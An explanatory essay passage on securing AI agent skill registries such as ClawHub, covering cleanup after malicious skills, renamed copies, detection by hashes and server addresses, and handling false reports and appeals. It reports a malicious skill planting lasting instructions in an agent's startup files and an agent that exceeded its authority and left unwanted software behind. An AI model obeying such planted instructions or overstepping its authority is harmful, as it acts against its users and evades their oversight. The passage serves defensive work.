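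Clean-ups can miss a lot. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that exceeded its authority and left unwanted software behind. After 18 hours, a second agent in charge of oversight had removed the main package and added a stricter rule. But it had missed 107 skill folders and a damaged index that no longer listed 17 of the original skills. The system was clean again only after a full review, three days after the incident.

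A malicious skill can also add instructions to the files that an agent reads at the start of every session. These instructions remain after the user deletes the skill, and the agent can't tell them from the user's own. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* recommends recording hashes of such files, so that software can detect unauthorised changes. A user without earlier hashes would have to read the files or restore them from a backup made before the installation.

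Code is the most durable derived copy, because a shop's program keeps the one-second rule whatever happens to the unit. If an agent recorded the unit's identifier when it saved the code, the shop could find every affected file with one search. Developers often copy code between projects without the identifier, so the shop should also search for the faulty pattern.

Even a complete log can't show exactly what needs repair. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that influenced a result from information that supports it. A log might show that an agent read the payment unit before it wrote a file, but the agent could have ignored the advice. The log gives developers a list of files to examine, some of which won't need repair.

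Research offers little help with deletion across many users. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works and finds far more work on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it. It identifies rollback (undoing the effects of stored information) as the rarest capability and lists deletion and the repair of shared memories among the open problems. Wang, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found no benchmark that tests the complete chain of records from a source to its effects.

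Under Wilson's proposed agreement, a contributor can withdraw the licence for a unit in an organisation's store, but the licence for the public commons is permanent. The operators could still revoke a unit that is wrong, because the licence allows them to publish it but doesn't require them to. But a company that accidentally published a trade secret couldn't use the licence to stop others from using it. The operators should then delete the text, since soft revocation would keep the secret in the store.

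### Malicious skills that return under new names

On 3 February 2026, ClawHub removed a malicious skill called clawhub, which users had downloaded 7,743 times. According to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, the attacker published a renamed version, clawdhub1, later that day. Users had installed it nearly 100 times by the time Snyk published its warning a day later.

Some attackers prepare the replacements in advance. OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* describes an account that published 28 versions of one automatic updater under different names. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also saw the same malicious skill return under new names or authors. They counted such copies separately, so their 76 malicious skills may represent fewer distinct attacks.

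A list of banned hashes would stop only exact copies. To catch altered copies, a store could look for parts that new skills share with revoked ones, such as an unusual sentence or the address of the attacker's server. Many skills in the ClawHavoc campaign relied on the same server, which Unit 42 found still active more than three months after the first public reports. Some later copies used a different server, so a store also has to recognise the method, which here was the fake prerequisite.

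Copies may also survive outside the registry. In the Paperclip case, Zenity Labs warned that the instructions might remain in other repositories, in directories that collect skills and on users' machines. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* states that they did remain, which goes further than the original report. A registry's operators can't remove copies held elsewhere, but they can publish the hashes and server addresses, as Zenity Labs did, so that other registries and users can search for them.

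### False reports and appeals

A quick removal process can also be used against honest contributors. The Hacker News reported in February 2026 that ClawHub had added a way for users to report skills. According to the Intelligibberish blog post *341 Malicious Skills Found on ClawHub* (2026), the registry automatically hid any skill with more than three reports. If that is correct, a payment company could have hidden a rival's skill with four accounts. This threshold doesn't appear in ClawHub's current rules, which allow action against the accounts of people who abuse the reporting system.

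How quickly to hide an entry depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the report is correct, h the harm from each use of a bad entry and b the benefit from each use of a good one. Hiding the entry during the review is worthwhile if

p × h > (1 − p) × b

which is the same as

p > b / (b + h)

If a skill might steal passwords, the harm from one use could be 99 times the benefit. The operators should then hide the skill even if the report has only slightly more than a 1% chance of being right. For a tip that might waste as much time as it saves, they should wait until the report is more likely right than wrong. Until then, they can label the tip as disputed.

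If a report of serious harm is enough to hide an entry, dishonest people have a reason to accuse their rivals of stealing passwords. Such reports should therefore include something the operators can check within minutes, such as the suspicious line or the server's address. The operators should also set a deadline and restore the entry if they haven't found evidence by then. If agents read a sound entry 200 times a day, hiding it for three days deprives them of 600 useful answers.

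ClawHub automates part of its enforcement against publishers. It checks every day for signs that a publisher is abusing the registry and can send an automatic warning. If a scan after the warning's deadline still puts the publisher over the threshold, ClawHub may automatically ban them. OpenClaw doesn't explain which signs count. If users' reports are among them, a group of fake accounts could help get an honest publisher banned.

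Banned publishers can appeal through a form. In May, OpenClaw's documentation also gave owners a command to request a new scan of a skill they believed the registry had flagged by mistake. A new scan can correct a technical error, but the same scanner may repeat a false alarm. An appeal should therefore go to a person who took no part in the original decision, and the contributor should receive the evidence in time to answer it.

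If the appeal succeeds, the operators should restore the entry along with its earlier confirmations, so that a false report doesn't send it back to the bottom of the ranking. They also have to notify everyone who received the original warning, because some of them will have deleted their copies or rewritten code that was correct.
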